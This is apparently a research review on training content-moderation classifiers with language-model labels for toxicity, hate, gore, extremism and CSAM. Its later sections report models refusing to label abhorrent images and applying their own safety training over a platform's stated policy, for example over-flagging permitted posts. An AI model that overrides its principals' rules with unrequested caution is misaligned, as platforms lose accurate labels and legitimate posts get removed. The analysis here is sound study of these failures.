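Most labeling mistakes don't pass into the classifier. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared language models with crowd workers on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it four or more times. A single crowd worker flagged 6% and 10%. Changing "you" to "they" in one friendly comment recommending an article changed Haiku's verdict from toxic to not toxic. All seven language models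 tested flagged direct address too often.

A classifier trained on these labels would probably learn to treat "you" as a sign of abuse, though Yue and Vance did not train one. Checking the labeler's overall agreement with people might not reveal the problem. On a sample of the comments, Haiku's ratings agreed with the crowd's better than the labels from Google's Gemma did. Yet toxicity appeared to rise as reply threads got deeper under Haiku's ratings, while it fell under both Gemma's labels and the crowd's. Replies deep in a thread use "you" more often, so Haiku made more mistakes there. Yue and Vance prove that errors that are equally common everywhere can only weaken such a trend, while errors that vary with the structure of a conversation can create one.

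Models can also miss hateful posts systematically. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), a benchmark of Bengali social media posts, people marked 46 of 500 posts as hateful. ChatGPT marked 9, Grok 10, Gemini 11 and Claude 26. Even if all the posts a model marked were among those 46, each model found only between 20% and 57% of them. A classifier trained on such labels would probably protect Bengali speakers too little, no matter how many posts the model labeled.

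In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) measured how much more patterned labeling errors harm a classifier than random ones do. They trained a small model on 2,818 examples to choose among named options, such as which department should handle a customer's message. Then they deliberately corrupted some of the labels and trained it again.

| Corrupted labels | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
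|---|---|
| 10%, at random | −0.2 |
| 20%, at random | −3.4 |
| 40%, at random | −8.7 |
| 20%, each to the option most easily confused with the right one | −7.4 |

The 10% result is indistinguishable from no change, though a loss of up to 1.7 points is possible. At 20%, patterned errors reduced performance more than twice as much as random ones did. Each row comes from a single training run on synthetic text. Khan and Misri also chose the confusable options partly by looking at the test items, which may exaggerate the difference. But their patterned errors were much milder than the selective labeler's, since about four in five labels for every option remained correct.

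A second language model relabeled the test items and disagreed with the original labels on only 3.5% of them. When the disagreement was over which option to choose, the second model picked the confusable one about half the time. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) reports a similar pattern for networks of linked items, where language models' mistakes tended toward a few plausible alternatives, which made them harder to handle than uniform errors.

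### Human labels against model labels on TikTok

It takes a direct test to tell whether a classifier trained on model labels is worse than one trained on human labels. The preceding points suggest that it should be, but people make systematic mistakes too, and model labels are so cheap that a platform can have far more of them.

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) studied hostility toward immigrants in German TikTok comments. They collected 277,902 comments from the accounts of six political parties and used a language model to pick out the 25,974 about immigration. GPT-5.2 labeled all of these, and six crowd workers labeled 5,000 of them. The 1,200 comments that received several human labels each became the gold set, and the other 3,800, which received one each, served as human-labeled training data.

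The researchers then trained four small language models on each set of labels, ten times each. They also tried active learning, in which a partly trained classifier selects the comments most worth labeling, often those for which its predictions are least certain, and a person or model labels only those. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the hostile and non-hostile classes. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The four middle columns show the results for the small models.

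| Training labels | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base | Labeling cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 530 human, by active learning | 0.714 | 0.703 | 0.706 | 0.704 | $44 |
| 3,800 human | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 | $316 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 | $4 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 | $28 |

When trained on equal numbers of labels, three of the small models did about as well with GPT-5.2's labels as with the crowd workers', and ModernGBERT did better with GPT-5.2's. When trained on all of GPT-5.2's labels, three models did better than with the crowd workers' labels, and german-bert did worse. Active learning had no reliable advantage over choosing comments at random with either source of labels, though the earlier filtering for comments about immigration may have already provided most of the benefit.

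This is good evidence that model labels can replace one crowd worker's labels for training, but weaker evidence about replacing trained reviewers. Each human training label came from a single person, and the crowd workers agreed with one another only moderately. Nobody tested 24,774 human labels, which would have cost about $2,060 at the same rate. Using 6.5 times as many labels from GPT-5.2 also brought fairly small gains, as we would expect if its remaining errors were largely systematic.

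The wording of the task strongly affected GPT-5.2's labels. GPT-5.2 and the crowd workers both answered whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. When Hakimi and colleagues instead asked GPT-5.2 for a single overall verdict, it flagged 30.2% of the comments rather than 21.8%. With the single verdict, it flagged comments about welfare and economic competition more often than people did, by 28.7 percentage points. The two-question version cut this gap to 0.7 points. Some systematic error therefore comes from the prompt, and a platform that knows about this error can easily remove it.

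Border control was different, because GPT-5.2 still flagged 49 percentage points more of these comments than people did, even with the two questions. The other versions the researchers tried, including an open model called Qwen3.5, flagged 45 to 63 points more. Hakimi and colleagues think the models reacted to words about borders appearing alongside negative language, whatever the commenter's position. Few comments were about border control, so the overall scores barely showed the problem, but someone who criticizes border policy without attacking immigrants could have a legitimate comment removed.

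Classifiers trained on AI labels were also more confident in their errors than those trained on human labels. With human labels, 2–14% of the errors had a confidence above 0.9, compared with 11–30% with GPT-5.2's labels and 21–39% with Qwen3.5's. Hakimi and colleagues warn that the confident false positives were concentrated on criticism of policy. This is probably because crowd workers disagree about such comments, which pulls the classifier's scores toward the middle, while a model repeats the same mistake, which pushes them toward 0 or 1. Platforms that send only low-confidence cases to human reviewers would then miss more of the mistakes.

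### Weaker labelers and partial repairs

Earlier tests with smaller labeling models had worse results. In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, Lu and Smith (2025) trained the same classifier on gold labels and on labels from two small versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. On tweets containing hate speech and offensive language, macro-F1 was 75.2 out of 100 with gold labels, 65.2 with labels from the 3-billion-parameter version, and 56.5 with labels from the 7-billion-parameter version. Accuracy fell much less, from 91.1% to 86.9% and 83.9% respectively, because the mistakes were concentrated in the rarer classes. With the Qwen labels, adding training examples also stopped helping sooner than it did with gold labels.

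Lu and Smith explain this by splitting the classifier's error into two parts. The first is the distance between the true labels and the labeler's typical answers, and the second comes from having a limited sample of those answers. More data shrinks only the second part. The error from the selective labeler's drone clips belongs to the first, so more data would not reduce it.

They also tried to repair the labels from the 7-billion-parameter model. Replacing its lowest-confidence labels with gold labels raised macro-F1 on the tweets only to 61.4. Running the model several times with different examples in the prompt, and using human labels wherever its label changed, raised the score to 74.1. This nearly closes the gap, but how much content people must still view depends on how often the labels change. The method can't help with kinds of content that the model mislabels every time.

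Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026), in *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, studied the milder task of finding names of people, places or chemicals in text. On four datasets, small models trained on a language model's labels scored within about 3 F1 points of the labeler. Clean labels would have given them another 9 to 17 points. Training the models to ignore suspicious labels recovered 0.8 to 2 points on average. This suggests that, for a safety classifier, effort is better spent improving the labeler than compensating for its mistakes during training. *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024) recommended GPT-4 as a cheap source of training labels but warned that a classifier built on them would magnify GPT-4's biases.

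### Safety models trained on machine labels

Two safety projects checked machine labels against human judgments. One of them, *ShieldCLIP* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026), modified CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into lists of numbers that image generators and other systems use. ShieldCLIP is a component of other systems rather than a safety classifier, but it learns from safe and unsafe labels in much the same way. Training keeps the numbers for safe items close to CLIP's originals and moves the numbers for unsafe items toward those of harmless counterparts.

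A language model rewrote ordinary captions to include harmful concepts, and image generators made images from them. The same language model labeled the captions, and two existing detectors labeled the images. An image counted as unsafe if either detector flagged it. To check the labels, 20 people reviewed 1,000 caption-image pairs, with three people judging each pair. The majority judgment matched the machine label for 86% of captions and 81% of images.

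Nearly one image label in five was disputed. If these errors were random and equally common in both directions, the learned score would be 0.62p + 0.19, where p is the true probability that an image is unsafe, and the classifier would still rank images correctly. The errors probably aren't random. An image was labeled safe only if both detectors passed it, so harmful images of a kind that neither detector recognizes would all be labeled safe, and the classifier would learn to treat them as safe. Poppi and colleagues acknowledge that labeling errors may carry over into the finished model. The 81% agreement is also not an estimate for the whole collection, because the 1,000 pairs were drawn equally from four combinations of safe and unsafe text and images, which are not equally common in the collection.

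Even so, labels of this quality were useful. With one image generator, the share of harmful images on a standard set of risky prompts fell from 38.1% to 3.5%. An earlier version, which treated every generated item as unsafe, only lowered the share to 21.8% and did more damage to CLIP's ability to recognize ordinary things such as food. By the new labels, 47.7% of the generated pairs contained at least one safe half, so the old rule very often labeled safe items as unsafe. The training method also changed, so better labels explain only part of the improvement. The detectors that labeled the training images also counted the harmful images in this test, although Poppi and colleagues ran further tests with a different classifier and with people.

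*Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) is about guard models, the safety classifiers that screen what users ask an AI system to do. For the paper, six students relabeled 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, a collection used to train such models, to create a dataset called AIMS. The students changed the binary label on 27.5% of the prompts, moving 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe.

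Ferrao and colleagues deliberately picked hard prompts, so the 27.5% figure isn't the share of wrong labels in WildGuardMix as a whole. They trained three classifiers on a tenth of the collection, averaged their predictions on the rest, and kept prompts with a predicted probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. About 70% of the selected prompts were adversarial, meaning that their writers had tried to disguise what they wanted. The label changed from safe to harmful for 18.7% of the adversarial prompts and 7.0% of the others. Some of the changes are probably new mistakes, because the students agreed with one another only moderately (a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

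Changing this many labels made surprisingly little difference. When Ferrao and colleagues trained a guard model on the same prompts with the original labels and then with the students' labels, F1 rose only from 0.800 to 0.811. The students' labels may have been nearly as noisy as the ones they replaced. The small gain also fits the finding by Menon and colleagues that mistakes on borderline cases do limited harm. The guard model was also built on a capable language model that could already recognize harmful requests to some extent, so it probably depended less on the labels than a classifier trained from scratch would.

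Having people review only the items a classifier is uncertain about misses its confident mistakes. A classifier trained on the selective labeler's labels would score drone clips near 0, so a filter that selects scores from 0.35 to 0.65 would never show one to a person. Uncertainty-based active learning and review queues for low-confidence cases have the same weakness. To find these errors, people also have to check a random sample of the items that the classifier confidently passed.

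### From comments to images

The formula applies to images as much as to text, since it only concerns how often labels are wrong and on what. We should therefore expect random errors in an image labeler to mostly cancel out with enough data. If the labeler always misses a certain kind of image, the classifier will likely miss it too, and more data labeled the same way won't fix that. The TikTok result also makes it plausible that a good image labeler could match a single hurried reviewer. Results on text don't show how often image labelers are wrong, or which images they get wrong.

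Labeling images and video can produce mistakes that labeling comments doesn't. A model that examines a few frames per video will tend to systematically miss violations that last only a second or two. A rule about how graphic an image is requires a judgment of degree, whereas the TikTok labelers answered two yes-or-no questions about words. They also didn't see the videos that the comments responded to, so the study is a poor guide to cases where the meaning depends on picture and caption together. ShieldCLIP involves images, but all its unsafe ones are synthetic, and a detector may make different mistakes on real footage.

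Violations were also common in the TikTok collection. About 22% of the gold set was hostile, roughly a hundred times the share of Facebook views that go to violent and graphic content. Judging by the error counts Hakimi and colleagues report, the classifiers trained on all of GPT-5.2's labels had a recall of about 70% and wrongly flagged about 15% of harmless comments. At a prevalence of 0.2%, their precision would be below 1%. The classifiers trained on human labels would do about as badly, so this result doesn't favor human labelers over models. But a small difference in false positives that hardly affects macro-F1 on TikTok could determine which labeler is better for gore.

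None of these studies trained one image classifier on human labels and another on model labels for the same real abhorrent images. This is understandable, given how many human judgments a gold set needs. Several people read each comment in the TikTok gold set, so it took about 4,350 individual judgments, more than the 3,800 for the human training labels. Repeating the study with gore would require people to view gory images thousands of times just to find out whether the model could label the rest.

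## How accurately models label gore and extremist content

People often disagree about the labels that serve as ground truth. When their judgements differ systematically, rather than through slips, this is called human label variation. In *Rethinking Ground Truth*, Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025) studied it in 300 posts about the 2024 state election in Saxony, all removed by TikTok. Several people labelled each post. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.81 on whether a post was political and 0.48 on whether it was intolerant, which is below 0.667, a common minimum for reliable labels.

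People seem to agree more about violence than about hate. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) compared collections of online messages that people had rated on four- or five-point scales. With five or six raters per message, raters were unanimous on 36% of messages when rating violence and 2% when rating hate speech. Part of this gap is probably because it is easy to agree that a message contains no violence at all.

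Clearer rules help people label content more consistently. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers labeled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. They started with a pilot of 100 posts, discussed every disagreement and wrote down rules for the hard cases. Their agreement on the full collection reached a kappa of 0.81, and most of the remaining disagreements were about rude, intolerant or threatening posts. We should therefore expect labels for gore to be more consistent than labels for extremist content. Consistent labels can still be wrong, though, because two people who wrote the rules together may make the same mistake.

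Models sometimes handle this disagreement badly. Ruiz and colleagues ran each model five times and compared how often it called a post intolerant with the share of people who did. The 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 matched the split among people much less well than the 12-billion-parameter version, though the two did equally well on whether posts were political. Lai and colleagues found that larger models were more confident than smaller ones when they chose a rating that no person had chosen. The largest model in that comparison had only 8 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about current models. But it fits the TikTok comments study described earlier, in which classifiers trained on model labels were unusually confident in their mistakes.

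Whether a model passes also depends on who sets the standard, since some of the Pinterest models matched a single non-expert reviewer but not the specialists.

### Zefr's comparison of models with professional reviewers

The most direct comparison on violent video comes from Zefr, a company that classifies videos for advertisers. In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. Each of three categories had 500 videos: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. Professional reviewers had labeled each video after watching up to the first minute.

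The models received the same minute of video, along with the title, description and thumbnail. Google's Gemini models received the video file, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama received still frames and a transcript. Each model answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the video featured alcohol, and a single "yes" put the video in the category.

The first three columns of scores below are for death, injury and military conflict. The last two columns cover all three categories.

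| Labeler | Precision | Recall | F1 | Overall F1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.87 | $419 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.88 | $25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.90 | $28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 | $28 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.86 | $459 |
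| People | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |

Of the 500 videos in the death, injury and military conflict category, 276 belonged there. GPT-4o missed about 99 of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash about 14, and people about 11. But Gemini's precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 43 of the 224 other videos, or 19%, compared with about 11 for GPT-4o and 5 for people. The harmless videos in this collection probably look more suspicious than ordinary uploads, so its false alarm rate on real traffic should be lower.

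Adding frames to the text doesn't seem to have helped GPT-4o. Its F1 on this category was 0.77 with text alone and 0.76 with both, while Gemini 2.0 Flash improved from 0.79 to 0.91. Levi and colleagues suggest that Gemini may understand images better because it can process video directly, or that GPT may be better with text. The first explanation seems more likely here, since GPT-4o's text-only score was no higher than Gemini's. But the models differ in many ways, so we can't conclude from these scores that still frames were the problem.

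The human scores are probably not a fair measure of how much better people are than models. The reference labels came from the reviewers, and the 0.98 came from a senior member of the team checking a sample of their verdicts. Someone who checks a colleague's work may let doubtful verdicts stand. The models had no such advantage, because a model that applied the rule differently from the reviewers was usually marked wrong.

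A few wrong labels would not account for GPT-4o's 99 misses, but they could easily explain the one-point gap in recall between Gemini 2.0 Flash and people, and perhaps some of Gemini's false alarms. In one case, every model flagged a video about a fictional serial killer that the reviewer had passed, and the senior reviewer agreed with the models' label.

Levi and colleagues also all worked for Zefr, which sells this kind of classification. A firm that combines reviewers with software has an interest in finding that both are useful, which is roughly the paper's conclusion. I am more concerned about the choice of videos. The researchers excluded extremely graphic material, and the category is much broader than gore, since advertisers may want to avoid even a calm report about troop movements. The results therefore apply to violent themes in general. Models might recognize extreme gore more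 easily, but they may also be more likely to refuse to label it.

The models are also old by now, and a follow-up on the same videos only partly fixes this. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) added models such as GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and reports that models were right on roughly 80–90% of the videos. Its main aim was to predict which answers were wrong, using the probabilities a model assigned to its possible answers and its stated confidence. For GPT-4o mini, a correct answer received a higher score than a wrong one 89% of the time. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, this was only 66%, where 50% would be chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the most accurate labeler in the first study, was thus one of the models whose mistakes were hardest to detect, though each test contained only 45 wrong answers. Asking models to reason step by step made them more confident without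 making their confidence more reliable.

### Newer models on Bluesky posts

Majumdar and colleagues provide better evidence on recent models. They tested Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Terra and several open models on their 4,000 posts. These included 1,000 random Bluesky posts, 1,000 that Bluesky had moderated, 1,000 similar posts that it had not moderated, and 1,000 from verified organizations such as news outlets and universities.

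Gemini did best overall. The right-hand column below follows from its published precision and recall, so it is approximate.

| Posts | Unsafe according to people | Recall | Precision | Safe posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From verified organizations | 0% | – | – | 0% |
| Random | 2.7% | 0.67 | 0.55 | 1.5% |
| Similar to moderated posts | 34.6% | 0.87 | 0.80 | 11% |
| Moderated by Bluesky | 83.7% | 0.97 | 0.88 | 68% |

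For the same model and policy, the false positive rate ranges from zero to about two-thirds, depending on which harmless posts are tested. The last row contains posts that Bluesky had moderated but the researchers considered safe, which are among the hardest safe posts to label correctly. A platform that tests its labeler on news photographs from reputable outlets could conclude that it almost never raises false alarms, then find that it flags most borderline posts.

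On a random sample of posts, Gemini had an F1 of 0.60, the open model Gemma 4 had 0.52, and GPT-5.6 Terra had 0.41. Bluesky's own moderation had 0.22 because it caught only 12% of the unsafe posts, though it made no false alarms. These scores are imprecise because the sample contained only about 27 unsafe posts, so each one changes recall by nearly four percentage points.

A rough comparison suggests that Gemini made more errors than the people who labeled the posts. Its verdict differed from the final label on about 136 of the moderated posts. The two annotators disagreed on 163, and a third person settled each case, so on average an annotator was overruled at most 82 times. Gemini therefore made at least 1.6 times as many errors as a typical annotator on these posts, and about twice as many on the similar but unmoderated ones. As with Zefr's reviewers, the comparison favors the people because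 they helped set the labels. They were also researchers working carefully through a written codebook, and a moderator with 14 seconds per item would probably do worse.

The main limitation for gore is that these scores combine nine labels, including graphic media, pornography, rudeness and threats, so a model could label gore poorly and still score well. There is some reason to expect models to handle gore well, though. Their instructions for graphic media mostly list visible things, such as heavy bleeding, a lost limb or a dead body, and also cover film scenes with actors and makeup. A labeler doesn't have to work out why someone posted the image. Bluesky already uses a commercial image classifier for this label and applies it when the score for blood, a corpse or a hanging passes a fixed threshold.

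### Judging how graphic an image is

Other platforms have rules that depend on how graphic an image is, which requires a judgement of degree. *Visual Affect Analysis* (Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar judgement by asking models to predict how strongly an average person would react to images that people had already rated, drawn from three research collections.

The models' predictions correlated strongly with people's ratings of disgust and fear (above 0.79). The correlations were much weaker for arousal, or how stirred up an image makes people feel (about 0.44 to 0.52). The models also tended to overestimate how intense people's reactions would be.

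Engineers can correct a consistent overestimate by raising the threshold. The low correlation for arousal is a bigger problem because it means the ranking is poor. For a rule about gore, disgust is probably more relevant than arousal, so these results are moderately encouraging.

### Errors of visual perception

A model may also misjudge an image because it doesn't see what is there. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 short questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. In 16% of the failures, the relevant item was partly hidden or overlapped something else.

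*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models. The two largest causes were missing a decisive visual cue (21%) and misidentifying an object, a person or a person's role (20%). Such mistakes could matter a great deal for violent content, where the label can depend on whether a person is lying in front of a vehicle or under it, or on which of two people is holding the knife.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that earlier models had sometimes got wrong, so their results don't show how often models misread ordinary images. The best models still answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. But a labeler has to be reliable across very many images, so they also asked four versions of each question four times and counted a success only if all 16 answers were right. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on 90% of the vision questions, Claude Fable 5.2 on 62%, Claude Haiku 5.5 on 26% and Gemini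 3.5 Flash-Lite on 4%. This standard is severe, but the results suggest that a platform should be careful about choosing a small, cheap model to label millions of images.

Increasing a model's reasoning effort would probably not help much. When Gemini 4 Carbon moved from low to high reasoning effort, its success rate by the same standard rose 42 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but only 3 points on vision tasks.

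Averaged across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. The inconsistent errors resemble random label noise, so running the model several times and taking the majority answer could remove some of them, but it would not remove the consistent errors.

People misperceive images too. In *HumanVQA* (2026), each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that people had missed. The models often missed different easy questions. Of 518 questions that at least 85% of participants got right, only two were missed by nine or more of the eleven strongest models. A second model could therefore catch some of the first one's perceptual mistakes, at least on images like these.

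### Why context decides whether content is extremist

The main problem with labeling extremist content is that people post the same images for different reasons, so recognizing images more accurately would not solve it. Suppose an armed group releases a video of an execution, and 1,000 people upload identical copies to a platform that bans support for terrorism. Some praise the killers. Others are journalists reporting the event, people mocking the group, former members warning others not to join, or investigators preserving evidence of a war crime.

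If 300 of the 1,000 uploads express support, a labeler that judges only the pictures has to mark them all the same way. Marking them all as violating gives 100% recall but only 30% precision, and it removes 700 legitimate posts, perhaps including the only public record of the crime. If the labeler marks them all as permitted, the 300 supportive posts stay up. A platform that also bans graphic violence outright could remove every copy under that rule, whether or not the post expresses support, but the rule wouldn't cover the many extremist posts that contain a flag or a speech and no violence.

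Captions help when they make the poster's stance clear, but often they don't. A caption such as "they did it again" could come from a supporter or a horrified witness, and a reviewer might need to check the account's earlier posts to tell which. Satire is even harder to label because its wording may be the same as that of the propaganda it mocks.

Most tests leave out this wider context. Majumdar and colleagues judged each post without the surrounding conversation or the pages it linked to, and the models saw the same material. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can apply a moderation rule, excludes account history and private platform data. This makes the comparison between people and models fair, but a high score would only mean that a model matched people who also lacked the context. A platform can give a model the account history, and the model could read far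 more of it than a moderator has time for, so context may eventually be an advantage for models. The extra context would also give them more opportunities to treat someone's religion, language or location as evidence of extremism.

Bluesky uses software to apply its labels for graphic media and self-harm and human moderators to apply those for intolerance and threats, a division that reflects the difference between gore and extremism. Disagreements between models give this division some support. For example, Gemma 4 classified a crude insult directed at Christ as intolerant, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5 classified it as merely rude. Two researchers reviewed the disagreements between these models and chose the better decision in each, but their choices agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.27. A more accurate model can't fix this, because people would first have to agree on which labels are correct.

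### Errors by language

The best-known failure in labeling extremist content involved Arabic posts. The 77% figure that York and McSherry repeat comes from documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked from Meta. It probably means that Meta's terrorism-detection algorithms deleted more than three legitimate Arabic posts for every violating one. These systems predate the models discussed here, so the figure can't be used to predict how well a current model would do. But it shows how badly a deployed classifier could perform in one language, even at a company with plenty of money and staff.

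Models can also flag too little. On the Bengali posts described earlier, four commercial chatbots each found at most 57% of the hateful ones. A platform could therefore remove too much in one language and too little in another, while its overall precision and recall look acceptable.

Levi and colleagues found that models generally did worse on videos in languages other than English. For example, every model put a Japanese video about caffeine addiction in the category for drugs, alcohol and tobacco. They don't give separate scores for each language, which would hardly be reliable with so few videos. About 18% of the videos were in Arabic, or some 270 across the three categories. If these were spread evenly, only about 90 would have been collected for the category of death, injury and military conflict, and only some of those would belong in it.

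Dave Willner, who has a commercial reason to be optimistic as a co-founder of the company that makes CoPE, writes in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* (2026) that performance across languages "remains difficult to test and confirm". One reason is that testing requires a lot of labeled material. To estimate a recall of about 90% to within five points, a platform needs roughly 140 violating items per language. For 20 languages, that is 2,800 items, and someone fluent in the language and familiar with the policy has to view each one. Dialects would add more. Without this work, a platform won't know whether its labeler works poorly in a particular language, but the work exposes a small group of people to more abhorrent content.

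### Refusing to process the material

Model labelers have two faults that human reviewers mostly lack. The first is that they sometimes refuse the task. AI companies train models to decline some harmful requests and may also add filters that block certain inputs, so a model asked to label a picture of a mutilated body may return no label.

Older models blocked some of the 1,676 images that Nowicki and colleagues submitted. Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked 88, or about 5%. GPT-4.1 blocked 34, all from a collection that includes nudity. The newer GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash blocked none. On the Bluesky posts, Gemini 3.5 Flash usually refused 0.1–0.2%, rising to 0.7% for posts that Bluesky had moderated, while the open models never refused.

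Refusals have therefore become rare, but even a low rate can be serious when violations are also rare. Suppose 200 of 100,000 items are abhorrent and the labeler refuses 100 items (0.1%). If all the refused items are abhorrent, half of the violations have no label. The true pattern is unlikely to be this extreme, but the rise to 0.7% on moderated posts suggests that refusals are concentrated on worse material.

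When a model refuses to label an item, the effect depends on how the platform handles the missing label. If engineers drop the refused items, the classifier never learns from the worst content, and the labeler's accuracy looks better than it is. Nowicki and colleagues note that the models that blocked images in their own study were probably scored on a milder set. If engineers count refusals as "safe", they introduce a systematic error that more data can't correct.

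Counting a refusal as a violation is better but not always right. Anthropic's models refused some of the harmless questions in *Humanity's First Exam* (1.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.6% for Claude Fable 5.2), while Kelly and colleagues recorded no refusals from Google's or OpenAI's models. A person could label the refused items, but would then see a concentrated stream of the worst material. Trying an open model first makes more sense. Platforms can also ask a provider to relax its filters, as Levi and colleagues did where the settings allowed it.

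### Following safety training instead of the rule

The second fault is that a model may label content according to its own safety training instead of the platform's policy. This is harder to notice because the model still returns a label. For example, a model trained to treat graphic violence as harmful could mark war footage as violating even if the platform permits it in news reports. Willner writes that even frontier models tend to follow their safety training in this way. He used to lead trust and safety at OpenAI, so he is well placed to know, but he is also selling an alternative and gives no figures for this claim in the article.

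The clearest evidence is about models built for safety. Majumdar and colleagues compared Llama 4 Scout, a general model, with Llama Guard 4, which Meta built from Scout and trained to recognize a fixed list of harms.

| Model and policy | F1 on random posts | Recall on moderated posts | Safe organizational posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, its own categories | 0.14 | 0.53 | 15.3% |
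| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | 0.24 | 0.61 | 4.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout, Bluesky's policy | 0.44 | 0.96 | 2.0% |

Giving Llama Guard Bluesky's policy helped, but it still missed more unsafe posts and wrongly flagged more safe ones than the model it was based on. We would expect this if its safety training interfered with applying the policy. Training a safety model to accept different policies doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Shieldstral, a small model designed for this purpose, flagged 34% of the random posts under Bluesky's policy, although people considered only 2.7% of them unsafe.

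General models were much easier to steer. Adding detailed rules to a bare list of labels roughly halved the number of posts they flagged and brought their labels closer to people's judgements. Willner's criticism therefore seems too strong for general models, though it may hold for some kinds of content. Even with the full policy, GPT-5.6 Terra flagged nearly twice as many random posts as people did. The cause could be its safety training or a stricter reading of the rules.

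A platform could separate these explanations by giving a model the same posts under two policies, one that allows graphic footage in news reports and one that bans it everywhere. If the model follows the policy, its labels should change for the news footage and stay the same for everything else. If the model labels the news footage as violating under both policies, it is applying a rule of its own, and a classifier trained on its labels will learn that rule.

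## Child sexual abuse material: what law and access allow

Any platform can run that two-policy test on war footage because it may lawfully keep the footage. Keeping CSAM is a crime for almost everyone, so almost no one can use the usual test of whether a model can replace a person, which is to give both the same images and compare their labels.

### Who may hold the images

UK law makes it an offence to take, distribute or possess an indecent photograph of anyone under 18, and only a few bodies have permission to work with such images. One is the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) explains that the IWF may view, assess and retain abuse imagery, and has helped technology companies develop and train safety tools for years.

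In Poland, the public hotline NASK-Dyżurnet classifies images that internet users report. Even the researchers who build its classifiers can't look at the illegal images. Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut (2024), in *Detecting sexually explicit content*, describe running their models on the hotline's isolated server and seeing only the aggregated results.

Police collections are just as closed. *Sensitive Image Classification by Vision Transformers* (He, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) mentions a Spanish system built with 5,000 abuse images from the police, and notes that neither the data nor the models are public. One co-author works for the Australian Federal Police, but the team, too, ran its experiments on lawful images, mostly from Reddit and public research collections.

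If a company announces that its CSAM classifier is 99% accurate, outsiders can't check the claim, because they can't download the test images and run the classifier again, as they could with news comments. This is probably why Ofcom's draft accuracy standards made an allowance for developers who had no access to the data.

What counts as CSAM also varies between countries, especially for AI-generated images. The UK bans AI-generated sexual images of children even when they are not photorealistic. The EU has no uniform ban. US federal law covers AI-generated images that depict a real child, and obscenity law can cover the rest, but the IWF cites a district court ruling that the Constitution may protect purely private possession. A classifier trained on one hotline's decisions will reflect the law of that hotline's country, so some of its labels may be wrong elsewhere.

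### Known files and new files

Most of the automation that already works depends on recognising files that somebody has seen before. *United States of America v. Stephen Johnson* (2026), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, describes Google's process. A trained employee or contractor views a file and classifies it as CSAM. Google stores the file's hash, but not the file itself, in a database, and its software checks users' uploads against that database. The simplest hashing methods identify only exact copies, while others give similar files similar hashes. Google's tool can also recognise part of a known video or a slightly modified version.

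A wrong entry in such a database would be an especially damaging systematic label error, because every match would repeat the same false accusation. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for these reports, therefore has its analysts review each image or video at least three times before sharing its hash. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, 78 companies use its list of more than 12.1 million hashes. If each hash stands for a different file, analysts have done over 36 million reviews to build the list.

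The reviews save much later viewing. Images of one child have appeared in submissions to NCMEC more than 1.4 million times over 20 years, and nobody needs to label each copy. In 2025 companies sent NCMEC 55.7 million images and videos, of which about 21.2 million were unique, so matching could in principle have handled the other 34.5 million.

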